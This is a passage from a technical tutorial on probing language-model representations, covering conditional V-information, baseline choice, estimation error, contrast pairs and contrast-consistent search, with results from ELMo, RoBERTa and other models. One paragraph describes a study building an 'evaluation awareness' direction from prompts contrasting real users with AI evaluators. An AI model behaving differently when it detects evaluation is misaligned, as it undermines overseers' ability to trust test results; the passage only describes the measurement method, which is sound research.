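Training a probe is a search for the best function in $\mathcal{V}$, and its loss on held-out data estimates the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy. If performance means negative cross-entropy loss, baselined probing therefore estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y)$. Conditional probing estimates how far the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy falls once the probe has the representation too:

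$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X)) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B)$$

A difference in accuracy can serve the same purpose, but it is not a number of bits.

Writing out the entropies shows how the two scores are related:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = \big[I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y)\big] + I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid \phi)$$

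The last term is what the baseline adds to the representation, which is what the representation has lost. In the coin example it is 0.9 bits, so the baselined score of −0.431 bits becomes a conditional score of −0.431 + 0.9 = 0.469 bits. If the last term cannot be negative, the conditional score is never below the baselined one. A positive baselined score then shows that the representation adds something, but understates how much. A negative baselined score doesn't show whether the representation adds anything.

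### Optional ignorance

It seems obvious that extra information cannot hurt, but this is true only if the observer is able to ignore it. Xu and colleagues build this into their definition of a predictive family and call it optional ignorance. Their version represents missing information by a special null input. With several variables, that approach needs a separate condition for every subset that might be missing, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable. Hewitt and colleagues replace the null input with an arbitrary constant. For two inputs, their condition requires that for every $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$ and every constant $a$ there is an $f'$ in $\mathcal{V}$ such that

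$$f'[b, r] = f[b, a] \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } r$$

The same must hold when the inputs swap roles. An affine probe meets the condition because its weights on $r$ can be zero and its own constant term can absorb any contribution from the constant $a$. An ordinary neural network can do the same with its first-layer weights. A network with a frozen random first layer may fail to meet it, because that layer mixes the inputs and training cannot separate them again.

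The proof that conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative takes one step from here. Consider any probe $f$ on $[B;\mathbf{0}]$. By optional ignorance, $\mathcal{V}$ also contains a probe $f'$ that makes the same predictions from $B$ whatever the second input is. Given the real $\phi(X)$, $f'$ has the same loss that $f$ had with zeros. The best probe on both inputs must be at least as good as $f'$, so

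$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[b, \mathbf{0}](y)\right] \;\ge\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[b, \phi(x)](y)\right] = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

Subtracting the right side from the left gives $I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) \ge 0$. Hewitt and colleagues also prove that this quantity is zero if $\phi(X)$ is independent of the label and the baseline taken together.

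### Why mutual information will not do

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information becomes Shannon's mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues took as the target of probing. Mutual information doesn't require choosing a family, but it also doesn't reflect how much computation a prediction requires.

Xu and colleagues explain this with encrypted text. Suppose that someone has encrypted a message with RSA, a standard method, and that the public key is known. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. To any realistic reader, only the plain version is of use. If $X$ is the encrypted text, $t$ is decryption and $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of ordinary language-processing functions, then

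$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0$$

Shannon's data-processing inequality states that $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for every function $t$, so transforming $X$ cannot increase its information about $Y$. $\mathcal{V}$-information does not obey this inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses $\mathcal{V}$-information to test datasets, points out that this does not contradict Shannon's theory, because a transformation makes existing information more usable rather than creating any.

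A neural network is such a transformation. Hewitt and colleagues compare BERT with a function that assigns an arbitrary, unique integer to every sentence. If BERT also gives different sentences different representations, both have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence, even though the integers would be impractical for predicting grammar. Conditioning on the whole input makes the problem worse, because $\phi(X)$ is computable from $X$ and so $I(\phi(X);Y \mid X) = 0$ for every model. The corresponding $\mathcal{V}$-information can be positive, and it measures how much easier the model has made the property to predict. Pimentel and colleagues had already seen that a perfect probe would be uninformative about the model. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a reason to give up mutual information as the goal, not to doubt probing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts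 from the same problem with deterministic transformations and defines a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

The distinction also affects Pimentel and colleagues' information gain, which measures what BERT adds to the baseline only if the probes are perfect. Their BERT probe received only BERT's vector, so it had to recover the word's identity from that vector, and any failure to do so lowered the measured gain. Such failures may have contributed to the negative gains in some languages. Giving the probe the static word vector as well would have removed the need to recover the word's identity.

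### The probe has to be able to combine its inputs

A small change to the coin example shows how much depends on $\mathcal{V}$. Let $\phi$ now be 1 where $B$ is wrong and 0 elsewhere, so that $\phi$ alone doesn't reveal the correct answer. $B$ and $\phi$ together still determine $Y$, because reversing $B$ wherever $\phi$ is 1 gives $Y$. The conditional mutual information is therefore still 0.469 bits.

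An affine probe nevertheless gains 0 bits. It can only add a fixed amount to its score when $\phi$ is 1, which pushes the prediction towards heads or tails regardless of $B$. Heads and tails are equally common among the errors, so the push helps on half of them and hurts on the other half. Because the loss is convex and the example is symmetric between heads and tails, a weight of zero on $\phi$ is optimal. A probe that can multiply the inputs can compute $B(1-2\phi)$, which always equals $Y$, and so gains the full 0.469 bits. A network with a hidden layer can learn the same rule.

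Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Placing a disc in Othello can flip the opponent's discs, so a record of who placed each disc does not give the current board. Garg used that record as the baseline and measured what the model's activations added to it. Adding the activations barely changed accuracy when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty" (76.8% to 76.7%), but raised it from 80.8% to 98.9% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

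The probes came from neighbouring layers, but the labelling more likely explains the contrast. Turning "mine" into "black" requires reversing the answer on every other turn, which a linear probe cannot do for the same reason that it cannot reverse $B$ in the coin example. A nonlinear probe on the activations did much better with black and white labels, covering 45% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. The near-zero gain reflects only what a linear probe can read from the activations, so it does not show that the model had failed to work out the board.

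Enlarging the family of probes never raises the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy, but it can raise or lower the conditional score, because the score is a difference between two entropies. For example, suppose the baseline is two fair coin flips, $Y$ records whether they match, and $\phi$ is $Y$ itself. An affine probe gets no information about $Y$ from the flips, so $\phi$ adds 1 bit, but a network with a hidden layer can compute $Y$ from them, so $\phi$ adds nothing.

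A positive conditional score under an affine family can therefore mean that the model has rearranged information that was already in the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues would count this as useful work by the model. Someone who wants to measure only the contribution of context can prevent this, for example by using a baseline vector with one entry per vocabulary word. An affine probe on such a vector can already assign any output probabilities to each word, so $\phi$ can't make information about word identity easier to use, at least for words in the training data.

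There is no agreed way to choose $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a property is encoded and decline to say which family is correct. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes basing the choice on the component that reads the representation. Conditional probing can also be combined with description length by conditioning on a baseline and measuring code length instead of loss.

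### Parts of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang left open why probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. The first layer may contain more information about grammar, or it may only have kept more information about which word is present.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to find out, with each model's layer 0 as the baseline. This layer gives a word the same vector in every context. They tested five properties in English text:

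- coarse part of speech, with 17 tags
- fine part of speech, with tags specific to English
- dependency label, the grammatical relation that links a word to the one it depends on
- named entities, such as people and places
- sentiment, positive or negative, for a whole sentence

Sentiment labels came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and the others from the OntoNotes corpus. Each probe was an affine map followed by a softmax. The sentiment probe's input was the average of the sentence's word vectors. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

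| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning shrinks the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for coarse part of speech, and from 0.18 bits to 0.13 for dependency labels. About half of the part-of-speech lead was information that layer 0 already provided, so both explanations were partly right. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning barely changes the comparison.

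The trend is easier to see in RoBERTa because it has twelve contextual layers. On coarse part of speech, a probe on layer 0 alone has a loss of 0.336 bits. The last two columns below show this loss minus the other published losses.

| RoBERTa layer | Bits left, layer alone | Bits left, with layer 0 added | Baselined score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.195 |
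| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

The baselined score for part-of-speech information peaks at layer 4 and then falls by a fifth, while the conditional score hardly falls. The difference between the second and third columns shows that layer 0 adds only 0.008 bits to layer 4 but 0.045 bits to layer 12. The later layers lose information that the isolated word provides but keep nearly all the information derived from context. Someone using only baselined probing would have concluded that RoBERTa discards grammatical information in its later layers.

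Fine-grained tags show the same pattern. For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the drop between layers 4 and 12 from 0.119 bits to 0.089. Conditioning again leaves the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged. The sentiment score peaks at layer 7 and falls steeply by layer 12 under both methods, from 0.181 to 0.060 bits with baselined probing and from 0.192 to 0.080 with conditional probing. A researcher cannot tell beforehand whether conditioning will matter for a given property, but checking requires training only one more probe.

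### Finite data and negative estimates

The proof of non-negativity assumes the best probe in the family and the true data distribution. An experiment uses the probe that training finds and tests it on a limited sample, so the estimate can fall below zero. The loss of 0.1 points on Othello-GPT is an example.

The published RoBERTa results contain other results that could not happen with ideal probes. Adding layer 0 to layer 4 raised the loss on sentiment from 0.545 bits to 0.549, and adding it to layer 8 raised the loss on named entities from 0.168 to 0.171. In the ELMo table, the conditional score for sentiment at layer 1 is lower than the baselined score, which is also impossible for the true quantities.

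Hewitt and colleagues also trained probes on layer 0 joined to a second copy of itself. The copy adds no information, so any change in loss indicates roughly how large these errors are. The loss changed by 0.001 bits for coarse part of speech, 0.002 for dependency labels and 0.004 for sentiment. The shift of 0.045 bits at RoBERTa's layer 12 is far larger. But the tables give one value for each setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few thousandths of a bit between layers should not be treated as meaningful.

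Estimates can also be too low on small datasets. The weights that multiply the zeros in $[B;\mathbf{0}]$ have no effect, so the probe on $[B;\phi(X)]$ has more working weights and can overfit more easily. A simple check is to shuffle $\phi(X)$ among the examples and repeat the experiment. The true conditional information is then zero, so the score shows the error to expect from training and sampling.

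Xu and colleagues provide a theoretical guarantee for the case of a single input. Suppose that the logarithm of every probability the probe assigns lies between $-K$ and $K$. With $N$ examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2K\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the estimate from fitting the family to the sample, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random noise. Simpler families have tighter bounds, but a family that is too simple will miss the relationship. The bound is too loose for most probing results. If the probe never assigns a probability below about 1 in 150, then with a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about 0.035 bits, nearly the whole baselined gap between ELMo's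 two layers on part of speech. Repeating the training runs and resampling the test data is more informative.

A negative value for a single example, however, does not indicate an error. "Pointwise" $\mathcal{V}$-information, the contribution of one example, can be negative when the prediction would have been better without the input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). In the coin example, $B$ contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits when it is right, $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits when it is wrong, and 0.531 bits on average.

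### Which baseline to condition on

A conditional score measures what a representation adds to one particular baseline, and a different baseline can change the result completely. Recent studies show this, though several of them subtract the baseline's score instead of conditioning on it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, probed for how strongly a speaker would stress each word when reading a sentence aloud. Their labels came from audiobook recordings and had three levels. A linear probe was 66.7% accurate on a contextual layer of the language model Qwen3.8 27B and 62.9% accurate on its embedding layer. The baselined score of 3.8 points is positive, so the contextual layer contains more than word identity, apart from sampling error. If anything, the score underestimates what the layer adds.

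The result changes if the baseline includes the rest of the sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained a recurrent network on random vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary, and it reached 66.6% without using a language model. The recurrent network is a more powerful classifier than the linear probe, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a modest amount of training on labelled sentences was enough to match the linear probe's result on a very large model.

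In *Character Information in Language Models*, whether an effect appears depends on the baseline. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They measured how much of the signal at the prompt's final token remained when the prompt only mentioned the word instead of asking about the letter. Some of the signal appeared to remain when the baseline was always guessing the most common answer. When the baseline was instead the best prediction from simple features, such as the word's length and the set of letters in it, the remaining share for the last letter was −0.01, effectively zero.

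This comparison is also a subtraction, so it cannot rule out that the model's vector contains something the simple features lack. A conditional probe given both the features and the vector would show whether it does. The study also varies whether the prompt includes the question, which is different from conditional probing. Including the question changes the text the model processes and therefore its activations, while conditional probing keeps the activations fixed and changes only what else the probe receives. An experiment can do both, for example by computing a conditional score separately for each prompt.

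Another approach is to remove the baseline from the representation before probing it. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested whether the speech models HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 represent words or only the sounds that make them up. They used regression to predict each activation vector from the current sound, subtracted the prediction, and trained a linear probe to identify the word from what was left. In the best layers of both models, the probe still identified words well after they had subtracted predictions based on sequences of three sounds.

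Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that regression can leave some of the unwanted information behind or take out too much. Subtracting a prediction based on $B$ can also add information about $B$ to the vector, as the first coin example shows. The average value of $\phi$ for a given $B$ is $-0.1B$, so removing the baseline by regression gives $\phi + 0.1B$. This equals $0.1Y$ where $B$ is right and $0.9Y$ where $B$ is wrong, so its sign always reveals $Y$. A probe on it gains a full bit, more than twice what $\phi$ adds to the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's own score as well corrects this, since 1 − 0.531 gives the correct 0.469. Huo and Dunbar make a similar comparison. For words of three to six sounds, their probe remained well above the 50.3% achieved by guessing the most common word for each three-sound sequence. Their conclusion therefore still holds, but a high score after regression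 would not have been enough to support it.

Conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information is also used outside probing. *REV* (2022) scores written explanations of an answer by how much they add to an empty explanation that just combines the question and the answer, and *RORA* (2024) adopts the same framework for judging explanations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information to compare two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. It calls them functionally similar for a task if neither adds anything to the other, which means that $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1)$ and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1 \to Y \mid Z_2)$ are both zero.

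They connect this to model stitching, in which a small trained map converts one model's representation into input for the remaining layers of another. If $\mathcal{V}$ consists of those remaining layers, with or without such a map in front, the conditional information is the extra loss that stitching causes, or zero if it causes none. The direction of replacement matters because a layer's input can always replace its output, with the layer itself as the required map, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded something relevant to the task.

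Comparing conditional scores across datasets also requires knowing the most that a probe could gain on each one. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for the total precision of those studies, using the reported sampling variances as the baseline. When the data shifted so that sampling noise dominated, the conditional score, measured as a gain in the proportion of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. (For a numerical target and a probe that predicts with a fixed Gaussian error, this gain is conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information divided by the target's variance.) The most that a linear probe could gain from the full input, which Garg calls the headroom, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model captured about 95% of the headroom both before and after the shift, so the lower score does not show that the representation had become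 much worse.

The baseline can also leave too little room for improvement to allow any conclusion. Garg re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier that used only words and character sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Both scored 98% on age, so conditioning on the text would leave at most two percentage points for the activations to add. The conversations came from language models playing users with set attributes, which made those attributes obvious from the wording. Such data cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users, even if the conditional score is near zero.

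## How affirmative and negative query pairs are built

Garg could not tell what Llama-2-Chat represents about its users because the wording of the conversations already revealed nearly everything. Researchers who write their own inputs can often avoid this problem by using pairs of queries that share almost all their wording. Subtracting one query's activations from the other's should then leave only the effect of what the pair varies, which can be the concept, its truth or its negation.

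### What subtraction cancels

Suppose that the text shared by both inputs contributes $s$ to a neuron's activation, and that the concept contributes $c$. If $x^+$ contains the concept and $x^-$ does not, then

$$a(x^+) - a(x^-) = (s + c) - s = c$$

Any single pair also reflects its particular choice of words, so researchers average over many pairs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, do this for a whole layer at once:

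$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-)\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the prompt's last token. They used 16 pairs of prompts like "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They scaled $v$ to length one and scored each new prompt by projecting its representation onto $v$.

Subtracting one member of a query pair from the other can recover information that an ordinary probe misses. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for intermediate values, which a model would have to work out on the way to an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best ordinary probe scored 0.19 even with up to 5,249 distinct questions, while minimal pairs (pairs that differ in a single element) scored 0.91. In Ouro-2.6B, the scores were 0.36 and 0.96. Subtraction removes most of the other variation between questions, which an ordinary probe has to separate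 from the value.

The cancellation is exact only if the contributions are additive, and a neuron's activation function $\sigma$ can make them non-additive. Suppose that $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and that the concept raises a neuron's input by 2. If the shared text puts the input at 1, the activation rises from 1 to 3. If the shared text puts it at −5, the activation is zero with or without the concept. One reason to use several sentence frames is therefore that a neuron can respond to a concept in one frame and not in another.

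### Four kinds of pair

The "negative" member of a pair may lack a concept, be false, contain a negation or end in "No", and each of these designs measures something different.

| What the pair varies | Positive input | Negative input | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a concept (ambition) | "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. | "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. | Most of the words |
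| Truth | The Sun is a star. | The Sun is a planet. | One content word |
| Polarity | A robin is a bird. | A robin is not a bird. | Truth and length |
| Answer to a question | Are cats mammals? Yes | Are cats mammals? No | Truth and the last word |

The ambition pair comes from *What are They Thinking?* by Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026). They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o follow the structure of each to write two examples, one with the concept and one without. The Sun pair comes from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* by Vicidomini (2026).

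A presence pair and a polarity pair can give opposite results for the same neuron. "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" are both about birds, so a neuron that detects the topic of birds should respond equally to both, and subtracting one response from the other would cancel them out. Finding such a neuron requires a pair in which only one input is about birds.

Polarity and truth are also easy to confuse. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, define polarity as whether a statement is affirmative or negated. They negate statements by inserting "not", which reverses the truth value. For example, the claim that the Spanish word "dos" means "enemy" is false, so its negation is true. Likewise, "No" is the correct answer to many questions.

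In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) combine two of the designs. They take a harmful statement and a safe one and follow each with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four inputs. In their "antagonistic" pairs, one statement is the direct negation of the other. Their "concurrent" pairs contain a stereotype, such as one about women's fitness to lead, and an independently worded positive statement. Subtraction cancels much less in concurrent pairs because the two sentences share few words.

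### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method that uses "Yes" and "No" pairs is contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). It trains a linear probe to judge whether an answer is true without using the correct answers.

For each question $q_i$, the researcher appends "Yes" to make $x_i^+$ and "No" to make $x_i^-$, runs the model on both, and saves the representation of the last token. The two representations differ in two prominent ways: one input ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS normalises each half of the data separately:

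$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average representation of all the inputs ending in "Yes" and $\mu^-$ the average for "No". If the word "Yes" adds the same vector to every representation, that vector is part of $\mu^+$ and the subtraction removes it. (Burns and colleagues also rescale each half, but consider this less important.)

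The linear probe, with coefficients $\theta$ and constant $b$, then turns each normalised representation into a probability $p(x)$ that the input is true. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, because exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is right. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. The confidence term is not enough alone, because a probe could satisfy it by giving every answer a probability near zero.

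| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row also shows why normalisation matters. Without it, a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would output 1 for every $x^+$ and 0 for every $x^-$, and so reach zero loss without using any information about the questions.

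Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the version with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]$$

CCS needs no labels because every term in its loss follows from how the pairs are made, with exactly one of "Yes" and "No" correct in each. The probe sorts answers into two groups but does not show which group is true, because swapping probabilities of 1 and 0 for 0 and 1 leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test data and reported the better one, which slightly overstates the accuracy of a probe that is close to guessing. They also describe a way to find the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so a sentence that joins them with "and"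 is also false. The group that this sentence falls into is the false one.

On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment to balance the two options, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Vicidomini's method for true and false statements similarly needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the differences $d_i$ within pairs are largest, using a standard matrix decomposition that depends only on $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. Swapping the true and false members of a pair changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$ but leaves $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged, so the direction doesn't depend on which statement is labeled true. But writing "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" requires some knowledge of astronomy, whereas anyone can append "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing the answer.

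Any property that one answer has and the other lacks would satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does, provided that the property does not always go with the same word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that normalisation removes the most prominent difference, the wording, and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) attributes much of the variation in CCS's performance to datasets whose pairs do not isolate exactly one property. It replaces the CCS loss with an eigenvalue calculation, and the eigenvalues indicate how well the pairs isolate a single property.

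### Separating truth from polarity and association

A simple pair cannot separate truth from polarity, because adding "not" changes both. Writing each fact in four forms (true affirmative, false affirmative, true negative and false negative) separates them. In psychology, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) used this design in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, measuring electrical activity at the scalp while people read sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, rebuilt their materials to test BERT. The resulting 72 sentences use 18 subject nouns, such as "robin" and "salmon", and nine category nouns.

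Imagine a neuron with the following activations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "A robin is a bird": 2.0 | "A robin is a fish": 1.0 |
| Negated | "A robin is not a fish": 0.5 | "A robin is not a bird": 1.5 |

Call the four values $AT$, $AF$, $NT$ and $NF$, with the first letter for polarity and the second for truth. Three contrasts summarise them:

$$\text{truth} = \frac{AT + NT}{2} - \frac{AF + NF}{2} = 1.25 - 1.25 = 0$$

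$$\text{polarity} = \frac{AT + AF}{2} - \frac{NT + NF}{2} = 1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5$$

$$\text{association} = \frac{AT + NF}{2} - \frac{AF + NT}{2} = 1.75 - 0.75 = 1.0$$

The third contrast compares sentences whose subject and attribute belong together (robin and bird) with sentences whose subject and attribute do not (robin and fish), regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies the link. This neuron responds to that match, and slightly to affirmative sentences, but not to whether the sentence is true.

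A researcher who used only affirmative sentences would have concluded that this neuron detects truth. Its activation is 2.0 for the true affirmative sentence and 1.0 for the false one, a difference of 1.0. That difference is always the sum of the truth effect and the association effect, so affirmative sentences cannot separate them. With negated sentences alone, the same neuron would seem to detect falsehood, because the difference between true and false is the truth effect minus the association effect, here −1.0. Comparing "A robin is a bird" with "A robin is not a bird" gives the sum of the truth and polarity effects.

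Fischler and colleagues found this pattern in people. About 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last term appeared, the scalp potential was more negative for false affirmative sentences and true negated ones. Both kinds have a mismatched subject and object, so they concluded that the brain response reflected the mismatch and not the falsity of the sentence.

In the four robin sentences, both of the higher activations in the association contrast come from sentences ending in "bird", so the neuron may be responding to the word alone. Comparing sentences about a second subject resolves this ambiguity. The neuron tracks the association if it is more active for "A salmon is a fish" than for "A salmon is a bird", and the word "bird" if the reverse is true.

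Bürger and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to every number in a representation. They set $\tau = 1$ for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p = 1$ for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and approximate the representation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

$\mu_i$ is the dataset's average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction that separates true from false in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. The product $\tau p$ is 1 for "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" and −1 for the two sentences about fish, so $t_P$ is the association contrast, apart from a factor of two. Vicidomini and others call $t_P$ the "polarity direction", which is misleading. Each dataset is either entirely affirmative or entirely negated, so the effect of polarity itself is part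 of $\mu_i$, not $t_P$. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), $t_P$ accounts for more truth-related variance than $t_G$ in early layers, but less by the middle layers.

Association may itself reflect how predictable the words are. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about the locations of cities. Log probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and at −0.63 for negated ones. The model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" was France. A neuron that responds to expected words would produce a strong association effect without representing anything about geography.

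### What the pairs fail to cancel

Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not those that always accompany the concept. If every negated sentence contains "not", adding more pairs will not remove that difference. A researcher has to match such a factor within each pair or make it vary independently of the concept.

The word "not" is the most obvious case. In the two-by-two design, it occurs equally often in true and false sentences, so a fixed response to it cancels out in the truth and association contrasts. That response remains in the polarity contrast, so the robin neuron's polarity effect of 0.5 could be a reaction to the word itself. Sadiekh and colleagues test for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the extra word but removes the negation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids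 "not" by changing "approve" to "oppose", a one-token swap that leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The two verbs may still differ in ways other than polarity, so several verb pairs would be safer than one.

Inserting a word also lengthens the sentence and shifts everything after it. Words can be misaligned even when both sentences have the same number of tokens. For example, if the first two words take one and two tokens in one sentence but two and one in the other, the second word starts at a different position. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore accepts a pair only if all five word boundaries fall at the same token positions.

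A word's position in a sentence can produce convincing but false findings. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. Some features appeared to respond to pronouns in sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentences, these features responded to the number instead, because they respond to whichever token comes first.

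Researchers can also measure the effect of word order and compare it with the effect they are studying. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) did this for words with two meanings in Llama-3.2-3B. In early layers, changing the meaning moved a word's activations by a median distance of 0.483, while reordering the sentence moved them by 0.113. In the middle layers, the distances were 0.546 and 0.223. Word order does not explain the effect of meaning in this case, but its effect in the middle layers was about two-fifths as large, which is too large to ignore when studying subtler concepts.

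Word frequency can confound the test if true statements tend to contain more common words than false ones. Crossing the subjects, as with the robin and the salmon, controls for overall frequency because "bird" and "fish" each complete as many true sentences as false ones. A word's predictability in context is harder to control for. To test its effect, Marks and Tegmark built a separate dataset of text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. If a probe trained on this dataset worked as well on factual statements as one trained on true and false statements, the supposed truth direction could be a direction for likely text.

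When the two sentences in a pair end in different words, activations read at the last position can differ because of those words alone. Vicidomini therefore ends both sentences with a full stop and reads the activations there. The last token is then identical, so any difference in its activations must come from earlier in the sentence. Without the full stop, the single truth direction looked almost as good as a full linear probe. The average gap in AUROC across six models was 0.016, compared with 0.094 with the full stop. Vicidomini attributes the small gap to the target word, which differs within each pair and lies along a single direction in the model's lookup table. However, a study of neurons that reads activations only at the full stop will miss any neuron that responds only at the word "bird".

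CCS cannot use identical endings when the answer comes last, and its normalisation removes only the average effect of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" affects the representation differently after questions about films than after questions about animals, some of its effect remains. Varying the answer words helps with a related problem. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) warns that a method can learn the output word instead of the grammatical construction when each construction has only one output word.

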